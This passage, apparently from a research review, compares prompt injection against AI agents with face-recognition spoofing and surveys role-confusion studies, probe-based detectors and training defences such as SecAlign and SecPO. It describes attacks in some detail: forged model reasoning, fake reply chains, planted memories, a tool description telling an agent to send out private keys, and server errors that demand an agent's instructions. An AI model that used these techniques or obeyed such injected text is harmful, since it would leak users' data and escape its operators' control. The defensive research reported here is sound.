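Ye and colleagues then kept the command and added a passage justifying obedience, written in the style of the reasoning the model writes out before it answers. The success rate rose to between 56% and 70% on every model, although the harness had labelled the whole page as tool output both times. They attribute the result to role confusion, in which a model mistakes text that sounds like its own reasoning for its actual reasoning. The models were OpenAI's from 2025, and newer ones may do better on this exact attack. The low success rates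 for the fake user command are still a poor guide to how well the same models resist injection in general, much as a detector's record on printed photos is little help in predicting how it will handle a face on a T-shirt.

Forged reasoning has no good counterpart among false faces. The nearest equivalent would be a visitor who opens a door by holding up a card with the words the door displays when it has recognised somebody. This would not work on a face recognition system, because the system keeps its conclusions in a part of the software that the camera cannot write to, whereas a language model's conclusions are in the same stream of tokens as the web page it is processing.

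Attackers can imitate the form of a message as well as its voice. The harness can keep outside text from producing the special tokens that mark roles, but much other structure is ordinary text that anyone can type, such as a quoted reply, a log entry, an error report or the end of a quotation. According to Trent, for example, the emails in the invoice campaign of October 2026 included fabricated reply chains, which made a single message from a stranger look like the latest in a long exchange. The chains were presumably meant to reassure the controller, but an assistant that reads the message receives the same invented history.

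A false end of quotation, or a false earlier message, hides a boundary. The nearest face attack is a tablet held so close to the camera that its frame falls outside the picture. The match is fairly close, but the defender against prompt injection has an advantage. While a camera provides only the picture, the harness fetched the email itself and can look up whether the mail server ever held the earlier messages.

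### Replay and memory

A replayed video is dangerous because the person in it is genuine. In its draft on camera-bypass attacks, ISO/IEC classes such a recording as an unmodified sample, a complete, unchanged capture from the wrong session. Text instructions can also be replayed, with no loss of quality. A copy of last month's instruction to forward an invoice has no moiré bands or compression faults to reveal that it is a copy.

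Replay attacks can exploit an agent's memory. An assistant with memory saves notes about the user and the work, and the harness loads them into later inputs. Suppose the assistant saved "forward the latest invoice to the accountant" without recording that the owner meant it only once. If the harness loads the note a month later, the assistant may forward another invoice. An attacker who can choose when the harness retrieves that note can carry out a replay attack, but the same failure can also happen without an attacker.

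Most of the memory attacks that researchers have demonstrated instead plant a false note. In February 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed this on Google's Gemini assistant. The user asked for a summary of a document containing hidden instructions to save false details about the user once the user replied with an everyday word such as "yes". The user's reply was real, but the attacker had decided what it would trigger. The false details then stayed in memory for later conversations. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, lists poisoned memory among four kinds of attack on agents that separate research teams published within about ten days in July 2026.

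A planted memory is much closer to tampering with the enrolment database than to replaying a video. Someone who gets their own face stored under the account holder's name can then stand in front of the camera and pass every liveness check. Both ISO/IEC documents leave such tampering out of scope. A planted memory has a similar advantage because the assistant later reads it from its own records rather than from a stranger's document. If the harness did not save the original source along with the memory, it cannot recover that source.

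### Signs, screenshots and other images

Many models accept pictures, and a picture can contain a command. McHugh and colleagues, of the security company Preamble, write that the command can be readable text in the image, text concealed in the image data, or a visual pattern that a model interprets as instructions. They also include commands in sound and video, including altered transcripts of YouTube videos.

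Robots can encounter false instructions in the physical world. Luis Burbano and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, put misleading signs in view of vision-language models that controlled drones and cars, mostly in simulation but also on a real robotic vehicle. The signs changed the models' decisions. The attacker only needed to put up a sign where the vehicle would pass, without breaking into any system.

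Physically, this is the closest match to a printed photo, since both are ink on a flat surface held in front of a lens. But print grain and flatness are useless as cues here, because a real road sign is also flat and printed. The vehicle has to determine who put the sign up and whether the operator wants it to follow signs of that kind, and it can't determine either from the sign's surface.

Screenshots raise a different difficulty for agents that operate a computer by looking at pictures of its screen. A single screenshot might show a document that the owner is writing, an open email and an advertisement, but the harness attaches one role to the entire picture. When the same material arrives as text, a careful harness can label each piece separately. A screenshot combines the pieces before any label is attached, so it can lose information about their origin that the computer had.

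### Tool descriptions, servers and the harness

In nearly all the cases so far, the false instruction arrived in the result of a tool call, such as a fetched page or email. It can also arrive in a tool's description, a short text, usually written by the tool's maker, that explains what the tool does and how to call it. The harness gives the model these descriptions so that it can choose among tools. The model reads them before it calls any tool and is supposed to follow them, at least on how to use the tool.

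In April 2025 the company Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack through a tool's description, which it named tool poisoning. The description of a tool supposedly for adding two numbers also contained instructions for the agent to read the user's private keys and pass them along with the numbers. The coding assistant Cursor followed them. The user only had to install the tool, not open a malicious page. Face recognition has no real equivalent, because a camera does not give the matcher written instructions for using it.

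False instructions can also come from the server behind a tool. In December 2026 a developer reported that Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool, after about an hour of normal use, had begun to return errors containing instructions for AI agents. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) describes a block of 7,153 bytes in a standard data format, worded as a demand from an "analysis proxy" that needed proof of the client's identity. The demand covered the computer's login name, its public address, the name of the agent and its model, the location of the project's code, and the agent's task, instructions and permitted tools, none of which the developer's requests had needed.

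He then checked whether somebody had tampered with the connection. A separate program that verified the server's certificate got the same response, and so did a different client, as long as it sent the official tool's exact identifying string. When the string was changed slightly, the server returned ordinary errors. He ran these checks on only one machine, and another forum user could not reproduce the behaviour, but Alibaba Cloud confirmed the practice. It called the responses a security measure against suspected automated abuse, triggered by a high rate of requests, and said it would stop sending such measures as prompts. The Hacker News found no sign that any agent had handed over data.

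The message in this case passed every check of origin, but its instruction was still only depicted. It imitated a protocol, in which a client normally has to send what the server asks for, but running a cloud server does not entitle a company to question its customers' agents about their orders. Alibaba Cloud's stated motive doesn't change that, because a depicted instruction remains one even if the sender means well. In biometrics, by contrast, whether something is an attack depends on the intent behind it.

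The last entry point is the harness. Constantin describes a flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, that Manifold Security published in July 2026. The assistant has nine built-in tasks that start when the user clicks. Its software detected the click but did not check that a person had made it, so any other browser extension could forge one with six lines of code and have the assistant read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. Manifold rated the flaw high severity by default, and critical for users who had turned on a mode that lets the assistant act without asking.

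In this attack, the model received a genuine built-in task, but the harness falsely recorded that the user had asked for it, so the attacker didn't need to persuade the model of anything. The equivalent false face is video from a virtual camera, a program that other software treats as a real webcam. The two attacks are very similar, even in the access they require. ISO/IEC notes in its draft on camera-bypass attacks that these require partial control of the device, and the forged click likewise requires an extension in the victim's browser.

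The table places the cases by both questions.

| Case | How it was made | Where it entered | Nearest face attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment commands on live websites | Bare command | Tool result | Printed photo (loose match) |
| Fake user command in a web page | User's style | Tool result | Mask (fairly close) |
| Forged reasoning in a web page | Model's reasoning | Tool result | None |
| Invented reply chains | Message structure | Tool result | Tablet with its frame out of view (fairly close) |
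| False details saved by Gemini | Bare command | Document, then memory | False enrolment (close) |
| Misleading signs | Image | Vehicle's camera | Printed photo (close physically, but print cues are useless) |
| Poisoned description of an adding tool | Bare command | Tool description | None |
| Alibaba Cloud's error messages | Message structure | Tool server | None |
| Forged click in Claude for Chrome | False event, with no text | Harness | Virtual camera (very close) |

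An attacker can easily combine different ways of making a false instruction with different places to put it. They can write forged reasoning into a tool description or a stored note, whereas a silicone mask is useless behind the camera. A defence that has been exposed to every way of making a false instruction, but only in web pages, has covered only part of the grid.

### Two meanings of "injection attack"

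In biometrics, an injection attack bypasses the camera. The ISO/IEC draft defines it as replacing the captured sample with another before the software extracts features. The attacker either substitutes a false capture device, such as a virtual camera or a simulated phone, or lets the real camera work and swaps the data on the way to the next component. The problem grew with remote identity checks, in which a bank asks strangers to film themselves on phones they control.

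Software security uses the word "injection" differently from biometrics. In SQL injection, from which prompt injection took its name, it means getting data treated as code, and the data usually arrives through the normal input channel. Most prompt injection arrives that way too, like the stranger's email in the inbox, so in biometric terms it is a presentation attack.

The two kinds of attack differ in whether the system's record of events is still true. When someone holds up a photo, the camera accurately records what was in front of it, and the mistake is taking the photo for a person. Similarly, the harness that fetched the stranger's email correctly recorded that the text came from message 7. With a virtual camera or the forged click, the record is false, because no camera captured the scene and the user made no request. By this test, Alibaba Cloud's messages were a presentation attack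 even though they came from a server, because the harness correctly recorded which server sent them. A hijacked mail server that reported an email from the owner which the owner never wrote would be the other kind of attack, because the record would be false.

This distinction affects which defences are worth borrowing. A better record of where text came from can help a model with the stranger's email. It does nothing against the forged click, because the attacker has corrupted the record itself. The remedy there is to secure the software that makes the record.

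Biometric standards treat the two separately. *Injection attack* (Carta, 2025) includes a diagram of nine numbered points of attack on a biometric system, from the sensor to the final decision. The published ISO/IEC 30107 series covers only the first, the sensor. The new draft, still in development in July 2026, covers only the second, the link between the sensor and the software that processes its data. Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* describes a European specification, CEN/TS 18099, as the only one in operation for camera-bypass attacks. A certificate under it would show that a product resists virtual cameras and swapped video. A buyer of AI software could easily mistake "injection attack detection" on such a certificate for a claim about prompts.

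### How NIST and a 2026 survey divide the field

NIST's AI 100-2 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (2025) sorts attacks on generative models first by what the attacker wants: to make the system unavailable, make it do the wrong thing, extract private information, or get round restrictions on misuse. It then sorts them by what the attacker controls, which can be the training data, the model, the queries or the resources that the model reads. Direct and indirect injection differ in what the attacker controls.

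Sorting by goal separates instructions that the table above groups together. An email that makes an assistant leak the inbox and one that gives it an endless task could both be bare commands in a tool result, and only NIST would put them in separate classes. NIST also describes commands that spread, as when an email tells the assistant to send similar emails to everyone in the address book. McHugh and colleagues make spreading a separate dimension of their taxonomy, alongside the route of delivery and the type of content. False faces have no equivalent, because one that fools a camera does not create others.

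NIST, however, merges most of what the two questions separate. It treats web pages, emails and stored documents alike, as resources that the attacker controls and that lead to indirect prompt injection. It mentions third-party plugins only briefly, under the supply chain, and its short section on agents describes security research on them as still in its early stages. It also doesn't distinguish a command that imitates the user from one that imitates the model's reasoning. It lists a technique called "style injection", but there the attacker tells the model to *answer* in a certain style, such as an unprofessional one that makes polite refusals less likely.

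*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 37 papers on attacks, collected up to October 2025, and sorts them by how the attacker produces the text. In 23 papers the attacks rest on human insight: 16 use templates written by hand, three have another language model write the text, and four encode the command in an unusual format. The other 14 use automated search, in which a program repeatedly alters the text and keeps the changes that work better. In 27 of the 37 papers, the attackers also tried to keep people from seeing the attack.

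"How was it made?" therefore means something different in the survey. The table above classifies attacks by what the words imitate, whereas Wang and colleagues classify them by the process that produced the words. Their category of handwritten templates includes attacks through an agent's memory, through log files and through poisoned training data, which have little in common except that a person wrote them. Forged reasoning would count as text written by a language model, because Ye and colleagues used one to write it. A forgery written by hand would fall into another category, even though the target model could not distinguish the two.

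The survey's division, however, includes text found by search, which a comparison with faces tends to miss. Such text may look like nonsense and imitate nobody, so it has no natural place among photos, masks and replays. The closest thing in face recognition is a computed pattern printed on a pair of glasses, which fools the matcher without looking like anyone. Wang and colleagues found that existing defences and benchmarks still rely mainly on handwritten templates, even though search accounts for more than a third of the attack papers. They conclude that defences can look robust without having been tested against text optimised by a program.

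## How models judge who is speaking

When an email assistant opens message 7, the harness places the stranger's text between markers that the stranger cannot write. A model could therefore find the role of any sentence by going back to the nearest special token that opens a message and reading the role name after it. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, prove that a very small network can do this. Their network has two layers, each with one attention head, a component that gathers information from earlier tokens. The first head marks the role names that come straight after a message opening, and the second looks up the latest of them.

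With different weights, the same network can follow two worse rules. It can guess the role from the wording, since short requests mostly come from users and blocks of data mostly come from tools. Or it can read the role name after anything that resembles a message opening, including an imitation typed in ordinary characters. In ordinary training conversations, the wording usually fits the role and nobody forges a marker, so all three rules give nearly the same answers. Training rewards the right answer regardless of which rule produced it. Face detectors failed in the same way when they learned the texture of one laboratory's printing paper, or the glare of its lamp, without learning anything about living skin.

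### Shortcuts in role training

Developers train models to respect roles, but this training can make a model less sensitive to who wrote an instruction. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data modelled on the instruction hierarchy, then gave it system prompts that restricted what it could help with. To each example they added a sentence telling the model to ignore the restrictions. The model should follow that sentence in the system prompt, where it comes from the developer, but refuse when it is in the user's message, where it has no authority. The fine-tuned model refused 99.8% of the time when the sentence was in the user's message and 99.2% when it was in the system prompt. Without the fine-tuning, the figures were 100% and 74%. The fine-tuned model had apparently learned to react to the sentence itself.

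GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but Wang and colleagues also observed shortcuts forming under controlled conditions. They trained Llama-3-8B on about 2,300 harmless examples to carry out the task in the system prompt and treat the user's text only as material to work on. When they swapped the contents of the two messages, the model's output hardly changed, because it followed whichever text resembled the system-prompt tasks from training. Adding swapped examples to the training data raised the share of attacks the model resisted in one test from 33% to 96%.

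The researchers then found another shortcut, in which the model gave authority to whatever stood nearest the start of the input. Putting a few general sentences ahead of the real task in the system prompt cut the model's accuracy on a simple password check from 100% to below 50%. Changing only the position numbers, which mark each token's place in the input, also made the model less likely to follow the system prompt. Wang and colleagues suspect that role markers are too weak a signal in a long string of tokens, in which case fixing one shortcut will just lead the model to learn another during training.

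### Reading the role from inside the model

A model that obeys a forged user command may have misidentified it as the user's own, or may have correctly identified it as coming from a web page and obeyed anyway. Behaviour alone cannot distinguish these explanations, so Ye and colleagues examined the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers each layer computes for each token in its context. They used a linear probe, which multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds them up, to get a probability for each role.

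In real conversations, text labelled "user" also sounds like a user, so a probe trained on them could learn either the label or the style. To separate the two, Ye and colleagues wrapped each passage of ordinary web text in the markers for system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool in turn. Because the words were identical under every label, the probe could learn only how the labels changed the hidden states.

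The researchers tried the probe on a chat with gpt-oss-20b about growing tomatoes. With the correct labels, the model's reasoning scored 85% on average as reasoning, and without any labels it scored 83%. When they put the whole conversation in a single user message, the reasoning still scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text. The probe had no chance to learn style, so the style of the reasoning must affect the hidden states in much the same way as the label does.

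An injected command usually sounds like a user but carries the tool label. To reproduce this, Ye and colleagues relabelled user messages from 200 real conversations as tool output and tested them on four open models with roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters. The user score still averaged between 76% and 88%, depending on the model, compared with 84% to nearly 100% under the correct label. The tool score never went above 20%. If the label had decided the scores, the user score would have been close to zero.

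This may explain why forged reasoning succeeds. In chat tests on gpt-oss-20b, the forgeries scored 79% as reasoning, while the model's own reasoning scored 68%. Ye and colleagues then had another language model rewrite each forgery, keeping its argument but removing the target model's style of writing. Across the six models they attacked, this cut the success rate from 61% to 10%. On gpt-oss-20b, smoothing out only the clipped syntax lowered success to 26%, and replacing only the phrase "The user" lowered it to 42%. The quality of the argument mattered far less. Forgeries that justified a harmful answer with something like the colour of the user's shirt succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible ones.

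Rewriting the style is less useful against commands that imitate a user, because users have no common style to remove. The researchers instead kept one command fixed and placed it in 212 different frames, some of which explicitly stated the speaker's supposed role. They hid the framed command in web pages that an agent had to summarise, and ran 1,000 trials on gpt-oss-20b. The attack succeeded 2% of the time where the command scored lowest as user text and 70% of the time where it scored highest. The score still predicted success after they controlled for the role stated in the frame.

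That is good evidence that role confusion and obedience are correlated, but somewhat weaker evidence that role confusion causes obedience, since a frame that raises the user score might also make the command more persuasive in some other way. The trials also used only one model and one command.

### Content cues and structure cues

Ye and colleagues think models judge who is speaking mostly by style. Edelman and colleagues separate *content cues*, the style and meaning of a message, from *structure cues*, the tokens around it that seem to show where it begins and who sent it. The correct rule uses only the structure cues that an attacker cannot write.

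To compare how much models rely on content and on markers, one experiment gave them a conversation and asked whether the message containing a certain snippet was a tool result. In one version, several real messages were run together inside a single message, so that the content suggested one sender and the markers another. In the other, every message was filled with random web text, which gives no hint about the sender, and forged markers were added in ordinary characters. Gemini 3.6 Flash was rarely misled by content but failed on forged markers. GPT-5.4 had more trouble with misleading content. The exact wording of the question affected the results, so they are better evidence that models differ than of how they rank.

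Attackers can forge both at once. Edelman and colleagues did this in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which an agent does office tasks and some of the tool results contain attacks. They wrote a fake continuation of the conversation inside a tool result, with imitation markers and a "user" who asked for the attacker's task. Some of these tasks are suspicious enough for a model to refuse them from anybody, so the researchers also measured how often each model did the same task when the real user asked. The table gives both rates, rounded to whole percentages, and the injected rate as a share of the real-user rate, with the highest share first.

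| Model | Done when the user asked | Done when injected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29% | 30% | 104% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 45% | 96% |
| GPT-5.4 | 50% | 48% | 96% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67% | 62% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 66% | 43% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 35% | 22% | 63% |

For four of the six models, a forged request worked nearly as well as a real one. The ratio above 100% for Claude Opus 5 is within the margin of error. Opus 5 tended not to do the injected tasks even when the request was real, so its low rate of carrying them out, fewer than a third, doesn't make it one of the more resistant models.

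Edelman and colleagues made the attack easier by switching off AgentDojo's usual formatting of tool results, which alters line breaks and quotation marks and so spoils some forgeries. With the usual formatting restored, the ratio for GPT-5.4 was still 86.6%, but the attack did not work on Opus 5. With JSON, another common format that also alters those characters, the ratio was about 83% for both models. Formatting tool results therefore helps in some cases, but it would be unwise to rely on it.

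They also built their own set of 24 tasks, any of which could serve as the user's request or the attacker's. The forgery succeeded at least 98.5% of the time on five models and 72.5% of the time on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most resistant model on these tasks, though it had shown almost no resistance in AgentDojo. Claude Opus 4.8, which had resisted best in AgentDojo, failed every time.

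### Training against one imitation leaves the other

An obvious remedy is to train models on many imitations and reward them for not being fooled. Edelman and colleagues studied the effect of this training in a toy model, a two-layer transformer that they could train from scratch many times. Its conversations consist of meaningless tokens. User and tool tokens come from different distributions, so each role has a recognisable vocabulary, and the model has to respond differently to each role.

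Training ran in three stages, modelled on how developers train real systems:

1. In pretraining, 90% of the text had no labels at all. The other 10% had labels made of ordinary tokens, much as the web contains some chat logs among everything else.
2. In instruction tuning, every conversation had real special tokens, and each role used its own vocabulary.
3. In adversarial training, half of the conversations included messages in which one role used another's vocabulary. The right response still depended on the true role.

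After the second stage, the model handled clean conversations and forged markers almost perfectly, but misleading vocabulary fooled it. After the third stage, it handled misleading vocabulary well but was fooled by forged markers. An attack that combined the two worked after either stage. Averaged over 64 training runs, the model's attention at first went mostly to the words of the preceding message. Later it went to the latest role name at what looked like the start of a message, whether that start was real or forged.

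This happened because neither of the last two training stages contained a forged marker, so a rule that trusted forged markers earned the same reward as one that ignored them. Adversarial training discouraged the model from relying on vocabulary but did not favour the rule that ignored forged markers.

A full-sized model, Qwen3.5-27B, behaved similarly. Before any extra training, it always misidentified who had sent a message, whether the imitation used misleading content or forged markers. The researchers trained one copy on each kind of imitation and tested both copies on imitations held back from training. The copy trained on misleading content got every new example of it right, along with 36.2% of forged markers in various formats, but it got 0% on forgeries of Qwen's own format. The copy trained on forged markers got 100% on formats it had never seen, including Qwen's own, but 0% on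 misleading content.

A developer would presumably train on both, and Edelman and colleagues accept that suitable training may make future models resist every attack in their paper. But the experiment gives reason to doubt that success against familiar imitations will carry over to an unfamiliar one. If the first copy had been tested only on new examples of misleading content, the problem would have seemed solved.

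### An alarm for mismatched roles

Role confusion is easier to catch than most model failures because the harness already has a record of the correct role. It fetched message 7 and labelled it as tool output. Ordinary software can compare that label with the role the model has assigned to the text, if there is a way to read that role.

Edelman and colleagues first tried quoting part of a tool result back to the model and asking whether the user had sent it. This check caught every successful attack in their test, but an attacker can plant an instruction in the tool result telling the model how to answer. With that instruction added, the check caught no attacks on Gemma 4 31B and only 25% on Qwen3.5-27B. It also requires a lot of extra computation.

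Their actual detector reads the hidden states instead:

1. The harness records which tokens belong to each tool result.
2. As the model reads the input, the detector takes its hidden states at each of those tokens, from every layer.
3. A linear probe converts them into a score for how strongly the token registers as something other than tool output.
4. The detector keeps the highest score in the tool result. An average would allow an attacker to bury a short forgery in a long, harmless page.
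5. If that score passes a threshold, the model's reading disagrees with the harness's record, and the detector raises the alarm.

The probe's training data contains only conversations with correct markers and messages made of random tokens, with no attacks among them. Because the messages are meaningless, the probe can learn only from structure. The approach builds on the probes of Ye and colleagues, who trained theirs on single messages and left open whether they would work as detectors. Edelman and colleagues tried more than a hundred single-message variants on each model, and even the best did clearly worse than probes trained on whole conversations.

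On both Gemma and Qwen, the detector caught more than 99% of the attacks with no false alarms. The harmless test cases included 512 ordinary tool-using conversations from a public collection, as well as clean runs of AgentDojo and the researchers' own tasks. The researchers counted only attacks that had fooled the model at least once in eight attempts, reasoning that missing an attack that never works doesn't matter. The detector also beat probes trained directly on examples of injections. This is the most encouraging result from the perspective of face anti-spoofing, where detectors trained on known attacks often failed on new ones, because this detector had seen no attacks that it could overfit to.

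The detector works only against attacks that imitate a role. The payment commands that criminals hide on live websites may not imitate anyone. If a model correctly registers such a command as part of a web page but follows it anyway, there is no mismatch to detect. The detector also fails when the harness's record is false, as with the forged click in Claude for Chrome. It needs access to hidden states, which the operator of an open model has but a customer of a closed one does not. A tool that returns a saved chat log might cause a false alarm, since the log contains real user messages. The test attacks did not include text that a program had optimised against the probe.

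A separate test shows how much a role probe misses when attacks are more varied. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) compared five ways of detecting injections from a model's internal signals, using 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless inputs on each of two open models. One was an adaptation of Ye and colleagues' probe that measures how strongly text registers as coming from the system prompt. Each method was scored by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random attack above a random harmless input, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The role probe scored 0.71 on one model and 0.77 on the other. It did better on attacks that had succeeded (0.82 and 0.80) than on those that had failed (0.63 and 0.76), as one would expect if role confusion helps an attack succeed. But a method that tracks how far the model's attention moves away from the user's task scored higher on successful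 attacks, at 0.95 and 0.89. These results don't apply to the Edelman detector, which uses a better probe on a narrower class of attack.

### Whether a readable signal drives behaviour

A probe can find information that the model itself never uses. If the role signal is like that, a probe could recover the source of a command even when the model acts as if it lacked that information.

In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of user messages that contained the same command, such as a sum to calculate. One message asked the model to carry out the command, and the other asked it to summarise a note containing the command. In the summary version the command is only a depicted instruction, even though the whole message has the user's role. A probe distinguished the two versions in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with an AUROC of about 0.92. This held even when the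 researchers reversed the link between quotation marks and role found in the probe's training data.

They then took pairs of prompts, one calling for a weather tool and the other for a calculator, and copied the role component of the hidden state from one run into the other. In layers 8 to 16 of Qwen, this never changed the model's choice of tool. In layers 18 to 22, it changed the choice 82% to 98% of the time, while copying everything except the role component changed it only 4% to 7% of the time. So the role becomes readable in earlier layers than those where editing it has much effect.

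In attacks on agents, the role signal gave much less control. On one group of AgentDojo tasks, 34.6% of attacks succeeded, and suppressing the role component left the rate about the same. Yu and colleagues derived a different component by comparing hijacked runs with resisted ones on similar tasks, and suppressing it lowered the rate to 21.2%. Components derived from one kind of source, such as chat messages, mostly failed on another, such as the agent's memory. Against adaptive attacks on Llama, a fixed edit did not lower the success rate, which was 26.3% without it and 27.4% with it.

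*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same gap between reading a signal and using it. The study gave models conflicting system and user instructions, for example one asking for JSON and the other for plain prose. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt in only 10% of these conflicts. Yet its hidden states predicted which instruction it would follow with 97% accuracy, compared with 80% from the type of conflict and the style of wording alone. On four of the conflicts, adding a well-chosen direction to the hidden states raised the rate of following the system prompt from 13% to 53%, while adding the direction that best separated the outcomes raised it only to 16%.

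These results count against defences that try to correct a model by editing its role signal. They also weaken the claim that role confusion is *the* mechanism of prompt injection rather than one important contributor. They affect the mismatch alarm much less, because it only requires that the signal accompany successful attacks, whether or not the signal causes them.

A detector can use information in a model's hidden states that the model itself fails to act on. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on eight open models, with between 2 billion and 2.8 trillion parameters, to detect whether the latest tool result contained an injection. On unfamiliar attacks, tasks and system prompts, the probes reached AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.98, although the models still followed many of the injections. When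 a probe's score was high, software inserted a short warning at the start of the model's reasoning. On difficult AgentDojo settings, this cut attack success from 47.2% to 2.9% on Qwen3-8B and from 34.6% to zero on Qwen3.5-27B. These results are compatible with Ye and colleagues' finding that injected text registers as user text, because a hidden state can encode both that resemblance and the presence of an injection, and the model can fail to act on the latter.

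### What decides between conflicting instructions

Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested whether labels influence models by comparing how often a model followed an instruction over a conflicting one when it came from the system prompt and when both were in the user's message. Placing the instruction in the system prompt raised the rate by 45 percentage points in Gemma-4-31B and 20 in gpt-oss-20b, but lowered it by 29 in Llama-3.1-8B. The rate hardly changed in two of the eight models. One of these, Gemma-3-27B, has a chat template with no separate system role, so no label distinguished the system prompt from the user's message.

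Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, separately varied an instruction's position, its role and a written description of its source, across 14 open models and nearly 1.9 million replies. Position had a large effect. When two conflicting lines were in the same message, between 72% and 95% of the replies that followed either line followed the first. When the lines were in separate messages, between 23% and 63% did. When an operator's policy at the start of the system message conflicted with a later line, every Qwen model followed the later line in most cases.

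More surprisingly, when the task was to call a tool or write a file, every model followed the policy *less* often when it was in the real system message than when it was labelled text in a user message, by 6 to 49 percentage points. Laddha and colleagues point out that the cause may be the policy's position rather than its role. Chat templates also put tool descriptions in the system or developer message, so moving the policy changes where it sits relative to them. The drop disappeared in formatting tasks, which have no such tools.

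Even the language of an instruction can serve as a cue. *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports that 12 of 13 models obeyed the higher-ranking instruction more often when the two instructions were in different languages, by 3 percentage points on average. The effect was relatively larger in models that followed the hierarchy poorly. A change of language makes the boundary between two pieces of text easier to detect, though it doesn't indicate which one has authority.

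These studies used harmless instructions, mostly a line long, so they measure how models settle ordinary disagreements, not how they resist attackers. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to rank developers above users. Among the replies that followed either side, these models followed the policy in the developer message 63% and 76% of the time, far more often than any Qwen model did. Yet in Ye and colleagues' agent trials, gpt-oss-20b usually uploaded the secrets when the command registered most strongly as user text, so a model can give weight to the developer's label in an honest disagreement and still mistake text on a web page for a message from its user.

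## Marking the source of text inside the model

An infrared camera gives a face recognition system information that is hard to fake with a printed photo. Some defences against prompt injection similarly give a language model a signal about where each piece of text came from, which an attacker can't forge by changing the text. The harness already has this information, so the problem is getting the model to rely on it instead of on the style of the text, which the models studied by Ye and colleagues largely relied on.

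Source labels are only partly like sensor readings. An infrared camera measures the object in front of it, so a better mask may fool it, but a source label comes from the harness's records, which the wording of a text can't change. However, a dark rectangle in an infrared picture is good evidence of an attack, while the label "email from outside" is not, because most email from strangers is harmless.

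### Delimiters and spotlighting

The oldest method puts the label in the text. In an example from *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024), the system prompt tells the model that a document will appear between two pairs of angle brackets and that it should never obey instructions there. An attacker can type angle brackets too, and in 2022 people defeated this kind of mark within days by imitating it.

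The same paper proposes datamarking, which inserts a chosen symbol throughout the outside text and tells the model about it. This is harder to get round because the stranger can add more of the symbols but cannot remove the ones that the harness inserts after the email arrives. The email will therefore always contain marks that the owner's own request lacks. Another variant encloses the text in a random string that the stranger cannot guess.

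All these methods rely on the model to apply a sentence in the system prompt that explains the marks, and it may not do so. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google's researchers tested Gemini with a version of spotlighting that inserted a marker after every eight characters of an email's sender, subject and body. The model became less likely to follow injected commands. But when the researchers varied the settings, they found that the markers worked mainly by breaking the attacker's words into unfamiliar tokens, which made the model less likely to recognise a command, and that little of the benefit came from marking the text's source.

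*Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, 2026) tested the random string on Llama-3-8B. It cut attack success from 32.5% to 15.8% on one set of attacks and from 21.3% to 2.1% on another. On a set of maths-tutoring tasks, however, attack success rose from 17.2% to 26.6%. The attacks were fixed in advance, so nobody had guessed the string. The marking was therefore reliable, but the model still followed commands inside the marked text.

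### StruQ and SecAlign

The next step was to train models to use the mark. In *StruQ* (2024), ordinary software called a front end receives the prompt and the data separately and arranges them in a fixed format. The developers then fine-tune the model on examples in that format. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) describe the format as a dedicated message type for untrusted data, called "input" in more recent versions. They note that forged delimiters or replies can still mislead the model.

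SecAlign keeps this separation and changes the training. Meta-SecAlign, its best-known version, works as follows:

1. Take a harmless instruction and its data, such as a request to correct a sentence, and the sentence.
2. Insert an unrelated instruction at the beginning or end of the data.
3. Have the undefended model answer the original request, without the insertion. This is the preferred answer. Its answer to the inserted instruction is the rejected one.
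4. Show the model the data with the insertion, and adjust its weights to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

In one test in *LocalAlign* (2026), attacks succeeded 92.3% of the time on an undefended model, 11.5% with StruQ and 2.4% with Meta-SecAlign. But attackers who adapt to the defence do much better. The same paper reports that a program optimising text against Meta-SecAlign quickly found injections that worked. Jia, Shao and colleagues had already found in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) that defences in general were less successful than reported once testers used adaptive attacks and more varied tasks.

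Chen and colleagues, some of whom had developed StruQ and SecAlign, compared fixed and adaptive attacks on Llama-3.1-8B. Six fixed templates, some of which imitated a finished reply followed by a new task, succeeded against Meta-SecAlign on only 1.8% of examples. Three adaptive methods succeeded on 85% to 95%.

They blame two features of the training. The first is that step 4 also penalises the model for drifting too far from the undefended one, to protect its general abilities. The penalty compares the two models on the injected input, where the undefended model tends to follow the attacker's instructions, so it keeps the new model close to the behaviour that training is supposed to remove. Their replacement, SecPO, changes only one term, using the undefended model's probability of an answer given the clean input instead of the injected input.

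The second is that the inserted instructions are too easy to resist. Chen and colleagues had a language model write eight candidate injections for each example, tested them on the model in training, kept the best and repeated this 30 times, so the model trained on the most successful of 240 attempts. Afterwards the three adaptive methods, none of which they had used in training, succeeded on 7% to 12% of examples. They then trained a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, on the saved injections and gave an attacker up to 800 attempts at each task in a sample from AgentDojo. The attacker succeeded on 81.3% of tasks with no defence, 78.8% with Meta-SecAlign and 8.8% with SecPO. Average scores on six general benchmarks barely changed.

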